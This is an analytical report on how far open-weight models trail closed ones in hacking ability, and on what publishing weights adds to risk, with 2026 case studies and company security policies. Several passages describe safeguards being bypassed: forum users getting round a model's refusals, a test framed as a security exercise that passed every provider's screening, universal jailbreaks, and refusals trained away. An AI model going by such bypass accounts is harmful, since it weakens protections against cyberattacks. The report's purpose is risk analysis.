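The newest measurement is for GLM-5.3, the next model in the series. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of Epoch AI's index that covers only hacking. Epoch AI built that index from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack.

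| Who measured it | Subject | Open models tested | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 | Hacking | Released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | Best available | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Best since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
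| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

These gaps all measure how long ago a closed model reached the level that open models have now, which isn't necessarily how long open models will take to reach today's best closed model. For example, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2 was only 3.4 months behind on another general index. It scored 51, the same as GPT-5.4, but by then the best closed model scored 60. AISI also warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

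### Publication as lost time

If someone else would publish an equivalent model in a few months, publishing now gives everyone access those few months earlier but doesn't permanently change who has the ability. The first developer to publish an ability causes all of this change, so publishing the same ability a year later adds nothing to it.

The chance of theft still matters until an equivalent model is public. If that is g months away and an attacker has probability p of stealing the weights, publication gives the attacker an average of g × (1 − p) extra months of access, assuming any theft would happen at the start. With a six-month gap and the earlier figures for a developer at SL2, an amateur gains 5.9 months and an OC4 attacker gains about nine days.

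The harm from the lost months depends on how defenders would have used them. Suppose a new model can find and exploit 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software. While the developer limits access to trusted defenders, they fix 15 percent of the remaining flaws each month. Once the model or an equivalent is public, many more people look for flaws and defenders fix 25 percent a month, but attackers can exploit any that remain. Count each month that a flaw is open to attackers as one "flaw-month". At a 25 percent monthly fix rate, the total number of flaw-months is four times the number of flaws open on the day attackers get the model.

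| When attackers get the ability | Flaws still open | Total exposure |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 1,000 | 4,000 flaw-months |
| After 4 months | 522 | 2,090 flaw-months |
| After 7 months | 321 | 1,280 flaw-months |
| After 7 months, with no fixes before then | 1,000 | 4,000 flaw-months |

The numbers are invented, but the last row doesn't depend on them. If defenders do nothing with the extra time, withholding the model delays the exposure without reducing it. If they work steadily, a delay within AISI's range of four to seven months removes about half to two-thirds of the exposure.

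Anthropic tried to use the time this way with a limited release of Mythos Preview, giving it to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before similar models arrived about five months later, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

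That is Anthropic's own count of flaws found, whether or not they were fixed. Some might have been found anyway. Epoch AI thinks a recent rise in reported flaws may partly reflect greater interest in looking for them. A fix doesn't protect anyone until users install it, and attackers can study a published fix to learn what was wrong.

Organisations without early access can also prepare. AISI points to advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to invest in basic security and use AI in defence. Basic security measures, such as installing updates promptly and removing old accounts, help even when nobody knows which flaw an attacker will use. Many organisations will be slow to take them, so they will benefit less from a four-month warning than a large software company would.

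### What counts as a similar model?

Publishing a model matters less if a similar one is already public, but two models can score about the same on one test and very differently on another. In CAISI's evaluations, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions and Mythos Preview scored 92.9 percent. On a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, they scored 41.7 and 80.1 percent. Someone who looked only at the science scores might conclude that publishing Mythos Preview would add almost nothing beyond GLM-5.2.

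Developers also choose which comparisons to report. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. But on a software test CAISI wrote, the model did significantly worse than Opus 4.6, which is older than both.

Private benchmarks, which developers can't see in advance, may measure the gap better. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts open models 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones, probably because developers can tune a model for questions they have seen. If so, public benchmarks make existing open models look like better substitutes than they are, and make the next release look less important than it is.

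Even within hacking, how far a model trails the best ones can depend on the test. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI planned to publish in July. In 41 exploit-writing tasks, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any code on the victim's machine. The best US models achieved it in 20 tasks on average. But in the simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. One success in ten might be enough for someone attacking many weakly defended networks, even though the average results suggest a large gap.

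The same problem arises for Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues treat GLM-5.3 as similarly capable. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scores 160 on Epoch AI's hacking index, below GPT-5.5 at 162 and Mythos Preview at 165. By that measure, no open model had caught up with Mythos Preview by late October, more than six months after Anthropic announced it. Mantell and Stewart caution that some scores come from only a few tests, so the five-point difference may not mean much.

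Price should also count. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid an average of $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5, and estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro at its developer's prices. An OC1 budget of $1,000 would cover 80 such tasks with Claude Opus 4.5 and about 3,570 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A new open model that is no more capable than existing ones could therefore help amateurs a lot if it is much cheaper, or small enough to run at home. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the performance of frontier AI within a year or less. Publishing a small model could give amateurs that performance sooner while making little difference to a crime syndicate that can already rent servers.

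### Small additions accumulate

Each developer can truthfully call its release only slightly better than the last public model, even when the releases together make a large difference. Epoch AI's scores for five open models are an example:

| Open model | Released | Score | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | May 2025 | 142.2 | |
| Qwen3-235B (updated) | July 2025 | 145.8 | 3.6 |
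| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 0.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 1.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | 3.4 |

No model is more than 3.6 points above the one before it, but the total increase is 9.4 points in under a year. That is more than the average 8-point gap between open and closed models, which Epoch AI compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Each model's uncertainty range overlaps with the next one's, so a developer could honestly report no clear difference from the previous model, even though the ranges for the first and last models don't overlap.

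These developers may not have justified their releases this way. But OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open models before publishing it, and some company policies and laws allow similar comparisons. If every developer uses the latest open model as its baseline, none of them has to account for the combined effect of all their releases.

The definition of marginal risk allows a developer to compare its model with baselines other than the latest public model, such as what people could do using web search or the open models of a fixed date. Comparing it with the latest model estimates how much risk the release adds, while comparing it with the open models of a fixed date estimates how much the risk has grown since then. If the total risk has become serious, having added only a little is a weak defence.

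Expecting a competitor to publish can also lead a developer to publish sooner. Suppose two developers have equally dangerous models, and each believes the other will publish next month. Each can argue that if it publishes now, defenders lose only a month. But if both would have waited without that belief, defenders lose much more time. A developer should therefore have better evidence for its forecast than the fact that a competitor could publish.

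Even a good estimate of marginal risk isn't enough to decide whether to publish. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has no way to weigh that risk against the benefits of release, and that it leaves out dangers nobody has thought of yet.

### The gap in biology

The best recent measurements cover hacking, and AISI warns against applying its results to other abilities. The lag varies with the task. Epoch AI, for example, found a lag of about seven months on questions about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly.

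OpenAI's retrained gpt-oss roughly matched o3 on SecureBio's biology tests but not in hacking. OpenAI had released o3 less than four months before gpt-oss, so open-weight models may have trailed closed ones by less time in biology than in hacking in 2025. This evidence is indirect, and it comes from one developer's comparison of two of its own models.

CAISI's biology tests of GLM-5.2 measured how often the model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. GLM-5.2 answered more often than the US models did, which is evidence about its safeguards rather than its knowledge of biology.

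A delay of a few months also probably helps defenders less in biology than in software. Software companies can fix thousands of flaws in that time, but defences against some biological weapons are hard to build, as Google argues in its framework. If a good defence will arrive in, say, five years whatever developers do, publishing a model six months earlier adds six months in which people can misuse it without that defence. Withholding the model prevents harm during those months, but probably doesn't make the world much better prepared when they end.

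### Are a few months worth protecting?

Nathan Lambert, who doubted that many people could run an open Mythos, also doubts that withholding it made a large difference. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) quotes an argument from a few weeks earlier that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April. Lambert expected more attacks, but as an acceleration rather than a new level of risk. By the end of October, after a wave of serious software flaws, Lambert still largely stood by this argument, but was nervous and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word.

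Supporters of open models add that withholding a model also deprives defenders of it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A limited release helps the defenders the developer selects, while everyone else has to wait for fixes.

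Fasano and colleagues think the head start was worth having, and AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare. Papadatos, who opposes publishing dangerous capabilities, told The Next Web that Delangue's claim is overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A hospital, for example, can't keep up with a ransomware gang that can change tactics in a week.

Both sides accept that open models will catch up, and what Lambert calls "acceleration" is the same as lost time. They disagree about how much harm attackers would do in the extra months, and how much good defenders would do if attackers didn't have those months. For hacking, the case for waiting is fairly strong when a model is clearly ahead of every open one and defenders are already using it to fix flaws. It is weak when an equally capable and cheap model is already public, or when the developer keeps its model closed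 without helping anyone prepare.

A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a closed model can complete tasks 1.8 times as long as those an open model four months behind it can complete, and 2.8 times as long if the open model is seven months behind. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend.

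The benefit of delaying publication recurs with each new model. As long as leading developers keep each one closed at first, defenders with access can stay several months ahead of attackers who rely on open models. Defenders lose that lead if even one leading developer starts publishing on launch day.

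## What happened when strong hacking models were published in 2026?

The events of 2026 are a partial test of the argument so far. In April, Anthropic kept a model with unusual hacking ability from the public. By about the end of August, anyone could download a Chinese model that came fairly close to it, and in November the British government reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks. It is much harder to tell how much the Chinese model's release contributed to that rise.

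### One restricted model and two published ones

On April 7, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to the organisations in Project Glasswing, with up to $100 million of free use. In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on the model and estimated that it was about seven months ahead of the trend at writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Epoch was less sure that the model was a big advance at finding flaws, since older models already did that well. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

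Z.ai opened GLM-5.2 to its paying subscribers on June 13 and published the weights on June 16 (Lambert, *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, 2026). CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model then available, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from helping to write exploits. About a week later, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reported that hackers in Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could bypass its refusals. Uren argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) that open models had by then made the debate about who should have Mythos moot.

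Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 but held the weights back for two weeks on safety grounds. It planned to use the delay to test and strengthen its controls, and in the meantime gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. A researcher at Concordia AI knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly justifying a delay this way, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The two weeks would have ended on August 28, and *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) dates the release to August, so Z.ai probably kept to its schedule, give or take a few days. The model has been downloaded about 410,000 times in a single month, according to its download page, *GLM-5.3*, which links to 37 compressed versions.

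Two weeks is a short head start. At the invented rate used earlier, defenders fixing 15 percent of the remaining flaws each month would fix about 8 percent in that time. Z.ai also reported that its models had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, but only 53 of them had been disclosed, according to an early count by the news site baeke.info (2026). Software makers weren't starting from nothing, though, because Glasswing's members had been fixing flaws since April. Z.ai acknowledged that it wouldn't be able to control what people did with the model after release, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

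### How close GLM-5.3 came to the closed models

Z.ai published scores for GLM-5.3 on three hacking benchmarks. CyberGym tests whether a model can crash a program, given a description of a known flaw. ExploitGym tests whether it can go further and run code of its own choosing. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in the part of Google Chrome that runs JavaScript and gives partial credit for each step towards full control.

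| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's model | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in 2 hours | 29 | 105 | 181 | 216 |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in 6 hours | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |

Accounts differ on whether the Anthropic model in the ExploitGym and ExploitBench rows is Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Either way, GLM-5.3 won only on CyberGym, by less than a point, and Epoch AI had concluded in June that the best models were close to the highest achievable score on that test. On ExploitGym, with six hours per task, GLM-5.3 solved about half as many tasks as the closed models. Barry's estimate that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind is more consistent with its results on these harder tests than with its CyberGym win.

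The increase over GLM-5.2 is at least as striking as the gap to the closed models. Z.ai used the same base model for both and made all the gains in post-training, the stage in which a developer trains a finished base model on practice tasks. ExploitGym results more than tripled in the two months or so between announcements. Anyone with GLM-5.2's weights, enough hardware and a good training team could in principle have done the same in private. Few groups have all three, but some states do. OpenAI's experiment on gpt-oss, in which retraining added little hacking skill, therefore doesn't generalise. A developer can test a model honestly before publishing it and still miss ability that later training brings out.

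### Epoch AI's test on Firefox

Benchmarks use old flaws and simplified conditions. Epoch AI wanted to know whether GLM-5.3 could attack software that people were using at the time, so it studied the "patch gap", the time between a software maker's fix becoming public and users receiving it. Mozilla publishes changes to the code of its Firefox browser before it ships the next version. In the meantime, an attacker who understands the fix knows about a hole that users can't yet close.

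GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on all six Firefox versions that were current between September 17 and October 26, according to *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026). An attacker could have read files on the computer of anyone who opened a web page containing the attack, including saved passwords and the cookies that keep people logged in to websites. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. Epoch AI gave the model 48 hours, and the fastest attack took 12.

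An OC1 operation, the lowest level on RAND's scale, has several days and up to $1,000, so on these figures it could only just carry out the attack. But Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox research, over ten times an OC2 budget. Some of that money paid for a realistic offline copy of the target and for early experiments. A criminal might skip much of this, but a beginner wouldn't know what to skip. So the first successful attack probably required an OC3 operation, while repeating it on the next version came within reach of OC1 or OC2.

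An attacker would still have had plenty to do. Lambert points out that someone has to set up a website and bring Firefox users to it. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, a June study of the same kind of attack, adds that the attacker must also choose targets and avoid detection. The attacker must then turn stolen logins into money or secrets before the victims notice. These steps are a real obstacle for an amateur, though criminal gangs do them routinely.

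The opportunity was also temporary. The attacks on the most recent versions of Firefox needed a second flaw that nobody had published. Epoch AI reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on October 27. Similar attempts on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing, although Ament and colleagues expect that they might succeed with better instructions or a stronger open model. Both browsers now ship updates every week.

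Epoch AI ran the test through hosting companies, so it didn't need its own copy of the weights. It presented the work as a security exercise, and no provider's safeguards stopped it, including Z.ai's. If Z.ai had kept the weights private and offered the same service with the same screening, Epoch AI would presumably have got the same result, but Z.ai could then have tightened its screening after reading about the test. With the weights public, if one host refuses a user, that user can go to another or rent a server to run the model.

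Closed models could already do similar work. In Anthropic's study, Mythos Preview built 8 working exploits from 18 recent Firefox fixes, and 8 more from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, without the source code. Anthropic's public models also built some when the company turned off their safeguards. These success rates aren't comparable with Epoch AI's six out of six, because the goals differed and GLM-5.3 could choose which fixes to work from. But Anthropic had a model with this ability behind access controls by June at the latest, and by September anyone could use a model that had it.

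### Attacks in the autumn

On September 22, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates without a comparable rise in attacks. By November 3, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) still had not observed a rise in exploitation to match the fixes, but its chief executive warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

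Three weeks later the assessment had changed. On November 24, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were using agent programs written for authorised security testers, together with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The programs work quickly, search exhaustively and cost little to run.

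The two November statements cover different things, so they contradict each other less than they seem to. The first was about the many newly discovered flaws, which attackers had not begun to exploit in proportion to their number. The second covered all AI-assisted attacks, many of which exploit old weaknesses, such as a forgotten access key or an unprotected API. The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses or the techniques. It added that the attacks are noisy, so defenders can easily detect them for now, and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all of them.

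The NCSC named Artex as the agent program getting the most attention. Someone reportedly used it in a break-in at the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. The NCSC also listed five similar programs (Cairn, PentAGI, RedAmon, Xalgorix and Darkmoon) and expects particular tools to come and go.

The number of newly discovered flaws was large. In remarks for the launch of the NCSC's annual report, which Martin covered on November 3, chief executive Richard Horne said major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The team behind the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in October. These counts don't measure the number of victims, because attackers may ignore one flaw and use another against thousands of companies.

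The month was nicknamed "Black October" after a rush of critical disclosures, including the PHP2Shell flaw and another in GitLab, a service for storing and managing code. Lambert cites a Wall Street Journal report that the specialists who respond to break-ins were under strain and takes this as a sign that the system was working. Neither the strain nor the PHP2Shell disclosure measures how many attacks followed. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance had a major security incident at the end of the month, but Lambert considers that industry a poor indicator because it has a very long history of hacks.

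The reports rarely give the people, time or money behind an operation, so the table is only a rough sorting by RAND's tiers.

| Evidence | Suggested tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Forum users getting round GLM-5.2's refusals | OC1 and OC2 | They swap simple tricks and want ready-made help |
| Attacks in the NCSC's November report | Mostly OC1 to OC3 | Cheap tools, known weaknesses, little effort to hide |
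| State-sponsored groups using Artex | OC2 or OC3 | A state can do more, but these operations rely on a common, noisy tool |
| European Commission break-in | Unknown | Reports name the tool but not the resources behind the attack |

How much publication helped the state-sponsored groups is hard to estimate, because they could often have broken in without a published model. Publication probably made their operations cheaper rather than giving them new targets. It may have helped the people in the first row more, though less than they hoped. In June, Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios that many of the AI-generated exploits and malicious programs in circulation weren't very good, and that attackers' skill with AI hadn't caught up with their ambitions.

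### How much came from published weights?

The surge in known flaws began too early for GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.3 to have caused it. Epoch AI's count of serious flaws at 21 notable organisations was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May, but Z.ai didn't publish GLM-5.2 until mid-June. Most of this early increase probably came from defenders with access to closed models and large budgets for using them. Palo Alto Networks, a security company that took part in Glasswing, said leading models had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in) in under three weeks.

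The rise in attacks followed publication more closely. GLM-5.3's weights came out at about the end of August, and the NCSC dates the rise from September. But the NCSC mentions both open models and resold access to closed ones, and doesn't say how much each contributed. The agent programs also matter, whichever model they run, and at least six were in circulation by November. Publication may have contributed a lot to the rise if most attackers used GLM-5.3, but it contributed little if most used stolen accounts.

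Better data may not arrive soon. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) explains that victims' logs often contain no trace of AI. In one case, Sophos could prove that attackers had used AI only because they had left their development tools on a device the firm could examine. Developers of closed models see misuse only of their own services. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* notes that the more sophisticated attackers may choose open models to avoid this monitoring.

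Like the other substitutes for published weights in the earlier formula, resold access lowers what publication adds, but only until the developer closes the account. Safeguards on closed models do fail. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that defeat refusals on almost any subject) in models from xAI and Google. Those companies can still fix their models afterwards, which nobody can do for the copies of GLM-5.3 that people have already downloaded.

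Strict safeguards also hinder defenders. Axios reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 during its breach, which involved OpenAI's models, because the guardrails on leading US models had blocked its requests for help. The looser safeguards that make an open model useful to criminals also made it useful to one of their potential targets. Published weights probably contributed to the autumn's attacks by making them cheaper, but the public evidence isn't enough to separate that contribution from other factors.

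### Would an open Mythos have been tolerable?

Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. He pointed to GLM-5.3, which in his view had crossed the same threshold of ability. Its weights had been public for over a month, and little seemed to him to have changed. Events could test the warnings of catastrophe, and Lambert thought those warnings were likely to be wrong.

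On October 30, Lambert revisited those people's warnings. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, had said in April that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states "would be an actual disaster". Anthropic had written that the fallout from the spread of such abilities "could be severe". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted that attackers would have previously unknown flaws to exploit in nearly all software and that "it would be chaos". Lambert considers the first two warnings exaggerated and Mowshowitz's more reasonable. He accepts that some chaos has arrived, so far mostly for companies that run large digital products.

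Lambert mostly revised what "fine" means. It now includes an expensive, forced change in how the industry writes and updates software, which Lambert expects people to muddle through. The word would mislead anyone who hadn't already expected a difficult period. Lambert also gives more credit to those who had predicted instability rather than collapse.

Two objections to the original claim are stronger than the one about word choice. First, Lambert inferred what would have happened in April from what happened after August, when Glasswing's members had already had almost five months to fix flaws. Their work may partly explain the calm in September. At the invented rates used earlier, giving attackers the ability on April 7 instead of August 28 would have slightly more than doubled the total exposure. Second, GLM-5.3 scores below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's hacking index, so it was a milder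 test than a leak of Mythos Preview would have been.

Lambert also judged too early. A month gives criminals little time to learn a new tool, choose targets and get caught, and the NCSC reported a marked rise in attacks only three and a half weeks after the revision. Even so, the rise the NCSC described is closer to Lambert's "acceleration" than to Wiblin's disaster, because it consisted of familiar kinds of attack that most victims could have prevented.

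Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* offers a different defence of open hacking models. It argues that criminal hacking does visible damage, perhaps billions of dollars' worth, so governments can wait for the harm and then respond. An AI planning to seize power would hide until it was ready, so the post recommends advance precautions only against that danger. This is a fair reason not to panic about any single release. But governments can respond only by addressing later models and improving defences, because the model that did the damage will still be in circulation.

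The programmer antirez considers leaks from frontier companies a more serious risk than open releases. Developers test open models before publishing them, and similarly capable models have usually been on sale for some time by then, whereas a single malicious employee can leak the newest model without warning. GLM-5.3 fits this pattern, since closed models were well ahead when it came out. His argument also implies that a leak of Mythos in April would have been worse than the release of GLM-5.3 in August. Lambert's critics say the same.

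### Do published hacking models lift attackers up the scale?

A published hacking model, unlike a published biology model, can make other companies' weights easier to steal. RAND's tiers count skilled work whether a person or a model does it, so an amateur with such a model can move up the scale. Every developer then has to defend against stronger attackers.

There is some evidence that AI makes unskilled attackers more capable. Mishcon de Reya reports Anthropic's finding that AI let people with little skill match the technical level of far more capable attackers. Those people used Anthropic's closed models, but an open model of similar ability should have a similar effect. The NCSC says the new agent programs provide "an uplift in capability", but also that they can do nothing that was beyond a typical attacker's reach. These statements can both be true, because the programs let attackers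 work faster and for longer, so one person can try things that used to take a team several weeks.

A hacking model helps attackers mainly with breaking into software, and to some extent with tricking employees. It can't give them a gang's money, an insider's access or a state's protection. An amateur with GLM-5.3 might therefore approach OC3 in attacks on software while remaining at OC1 in bribery and burglary. RAND's single ranking has no level for that mix of abilities.

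RAND gave amateurs a moderate chance against software that the victim hasn't updated. Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 attacked fully updated browsers to get passwords and login cookies, which are useful for getting into a company. This suggests that published hacking models matter for weight theft mainly at SL1 and SL2, where developers may be relying on attackers not having a staff member's login or an unknown flaw. A developer at SL3 has already planned for an intruder with either.

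If five OC2 groups try to steal an SL2 developer's weights, each with the 10 percent chance of success assumed earlier, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. If another company publishes a hacking model that doubles each group's chance to 20 percent, the figure rises to 67 percent. If the groups become as capable as OC3, with a 60 percent chance each, it rises to 99 percent. These calculations treat the attempts as independent, which exaggerates the totals, and assume that the developer doesn't respond.

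This creates a problem for judging releases by who would otherwise have stolen the model. Each group's p rises when someone else publishes a hacking model, so 1 − p falls, and the SL2 developer can correctly say that publishing its own weights would now add less. But those weights became less safe because of a release the developer may have opposed. The company that published the hacking model would count only the people who gained that model, and not what they then stole with it.

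Defenders can use the same models, and leading developers have better closed models to search their own systems. The noise that the NCSC describes also helps any company that monitors its network. But Dave Chismon, an NCSC official, argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers do. Smaller developers and hosting companies are likely to lose more protection than Anthropic or Google because they have fewer people to act on what a model finds.

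Some defences depend less than others on how capable the attacker's software is. A patched server is secure only until someone finds the next flaw, and open models have made that search easier. But the hardware limit on outgoing data that RAND recommends for SL4 slows down an amateur with GLM-5.3 and an intelligence service equally.

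## How do company policies and laws reconcile weight security with open release?

Suppose a company requires SL3, the security level meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders, for any model that can help people make biological weapons. Publishing such a model would give it to every crime syndicate, so the policy seems to forbid publication. The same conflict arises wherever a policy ties a security level to a dangerous ability.

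Companies and lawmakers avoid a conflict between weight security and open release in different ways. Google has written exceptions into its framework. OpenAI and Meta ask whether a model would still be safe after outsiders retrained it. European and Californian rules require security only for weights that are still secret.

### Google's exceptions

Google recommends security levels from 2+ to 4, depending on what a model can do. It can accept less if it considers the actual security adequate, for example because other developers protect similar models no better. It can also accept less if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. Both exceptions also cover models that automate AI research, so Google could in principle publish those, even though it recommends level 4 for them and warns that a theft could be catastrophic. It gives no method for weighing benefits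 against risks, and it admits that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

Google also has to find that its safeguards reduce the risk from a release to an acceptable level. For a model that reaches a critical capability level, it must support this finding with a structured argument called a safety case. The exception for open release covers security but not this requirement. Google's list of possible safeguards includes monitoring, account moderation, user verification and fixing jailbreaks, none of which Google could apply to a downloaded copy. It could still argue that other public models have the same ability and weaker safeguards, so releasing one more adds little risk. Google could not make that argument for a dangerous model unlike any already public, so the security exception alone would not be enough to allow its release.

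The clause about other developers' security is looser because it isn't limited to published models. Suppose Google has a model at SL4 and a competitor has a similar closed model at SL2. On the earlier illustrative figures, an OC3 attacker has a 5 percent chance of stealing Google's model and a 60 percent chance of stealing the competitor's. If the attempts are independent, the attacker has a 62 percent chance of getting at least one. If Google also drops to SL2, this rises to 84 percent. Google's security is therefore less valuable when a competitor's model is badly guarded, but it still helps considerably. If the competitor had published its model, the chance would be 100 percent regardless of Google's security.

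### OpenAI's threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires security controls during development for a model that reaches the High threshold, and strong safeguards before deployment. OpenAI's gpt-oss stayed below that threshold. The framework lists releasing the weights as an example of a change that can require a new assessment, even if customers have been using the model for months. Testers should then fine-tune the model, because anyone with the weights could do so.

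OpenAI lists three kinds of evidence that could show malicious users can't cause severe harm with a model: it reliably refuses to help, monitoring catches misuse in time, or only trusted people have access. Once OpenAI publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor use or control access, and users can train the refusals away. A model rated High would therefore almost certainly fail to meet the standard, so in practice OpenAI can publish only models below High.

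A model below OpenAI's High threshold could still help with smaller attacks. OpenAI counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and it handles smaller attacks under other policies.

OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google only has to match the security of similar models. The requirement to stay more protective makes OpenAI's clause hard to use for an open release. If OpenAI and the other developer both published their weights, OpenAI's model could be better protected only through something built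 into the weights, such as more thorough filtering of the training data.

These clauses may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework after its Astra model came close to Critical, the highest threshold, in hacking. On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached that threshold. Its announcement, *Path to Astra*, still linked to the April 2025 version of the framework, which requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls for such a model.

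### Meta's ratings

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) introduced the company's current policy, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, in April 2026. The framework rates models as moderate or lower, High, or Critical. For a model rated moderate or lower, the security measures depend on how Meta plans to deploy it. For a High model, Meta tightens access to the weights and adds protection against theft and tampering. For Critical models, the most dangerous, Meta promises to prevent theft and tampering only as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. The ratings don't specify which attackers the security has to stop.

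Meta can deploy a model rated High or Critical risk only after safeguards have reduced that risk to moderate or lower. If it plans to publish the weights, it has to consider adversaries who can retrain the model. Its testers also train the model on the dangerous subject to estimate how capable anyone could make it.

The rating can therefore depend on the release plan. In hacking, a model stays at Moderate or lower if its success rate within ten attempts is below 75 percent in every category of simple challenges. Suppose a model reaches 70 percent as it is and 80 percent after fine-tuning. Meta could offer it through an API that doesn't allow fine-tuning. For an open release, Meta would provisionally rate it High and have to run harder tests, such as an attack on a whole company network.

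Meta's example for biology suits open release less well. It requires at least 80 percent refusals or safe responses on a biological weapons test, and at least 40 percent when testers use typical attacks to get around the refusals. Even for a closed model, a 40 percent threshold allows many attacks to succeed. For published weights, the scores would mean little unless Meta measured them after retraining the model, which its general approach to open releases implies it would do.

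Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reported in August that Meta planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. Under its own framework, Meta would need evidence that the model's risk stays moderate or lower after retraining. It would also have to publish or update a report on the model's risks, because moving from closed to open release can change the risk assessment.

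Anthropic hasn't had to resolve the conflict, because it keeps the weights of its Claude models closed. If it ever published the kind of model it wants the whole industry to guard at SL4, it would have to explain what had changed.

### Laws that cover only secret weights

The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 describes how developers can comply. Under the Code, a developer must define which attackers its security is meant to stop, considering its models' current and expected capabilities. Those attackers must include insiders and non-state outsiders, which together resemble RAND's OC3 category.

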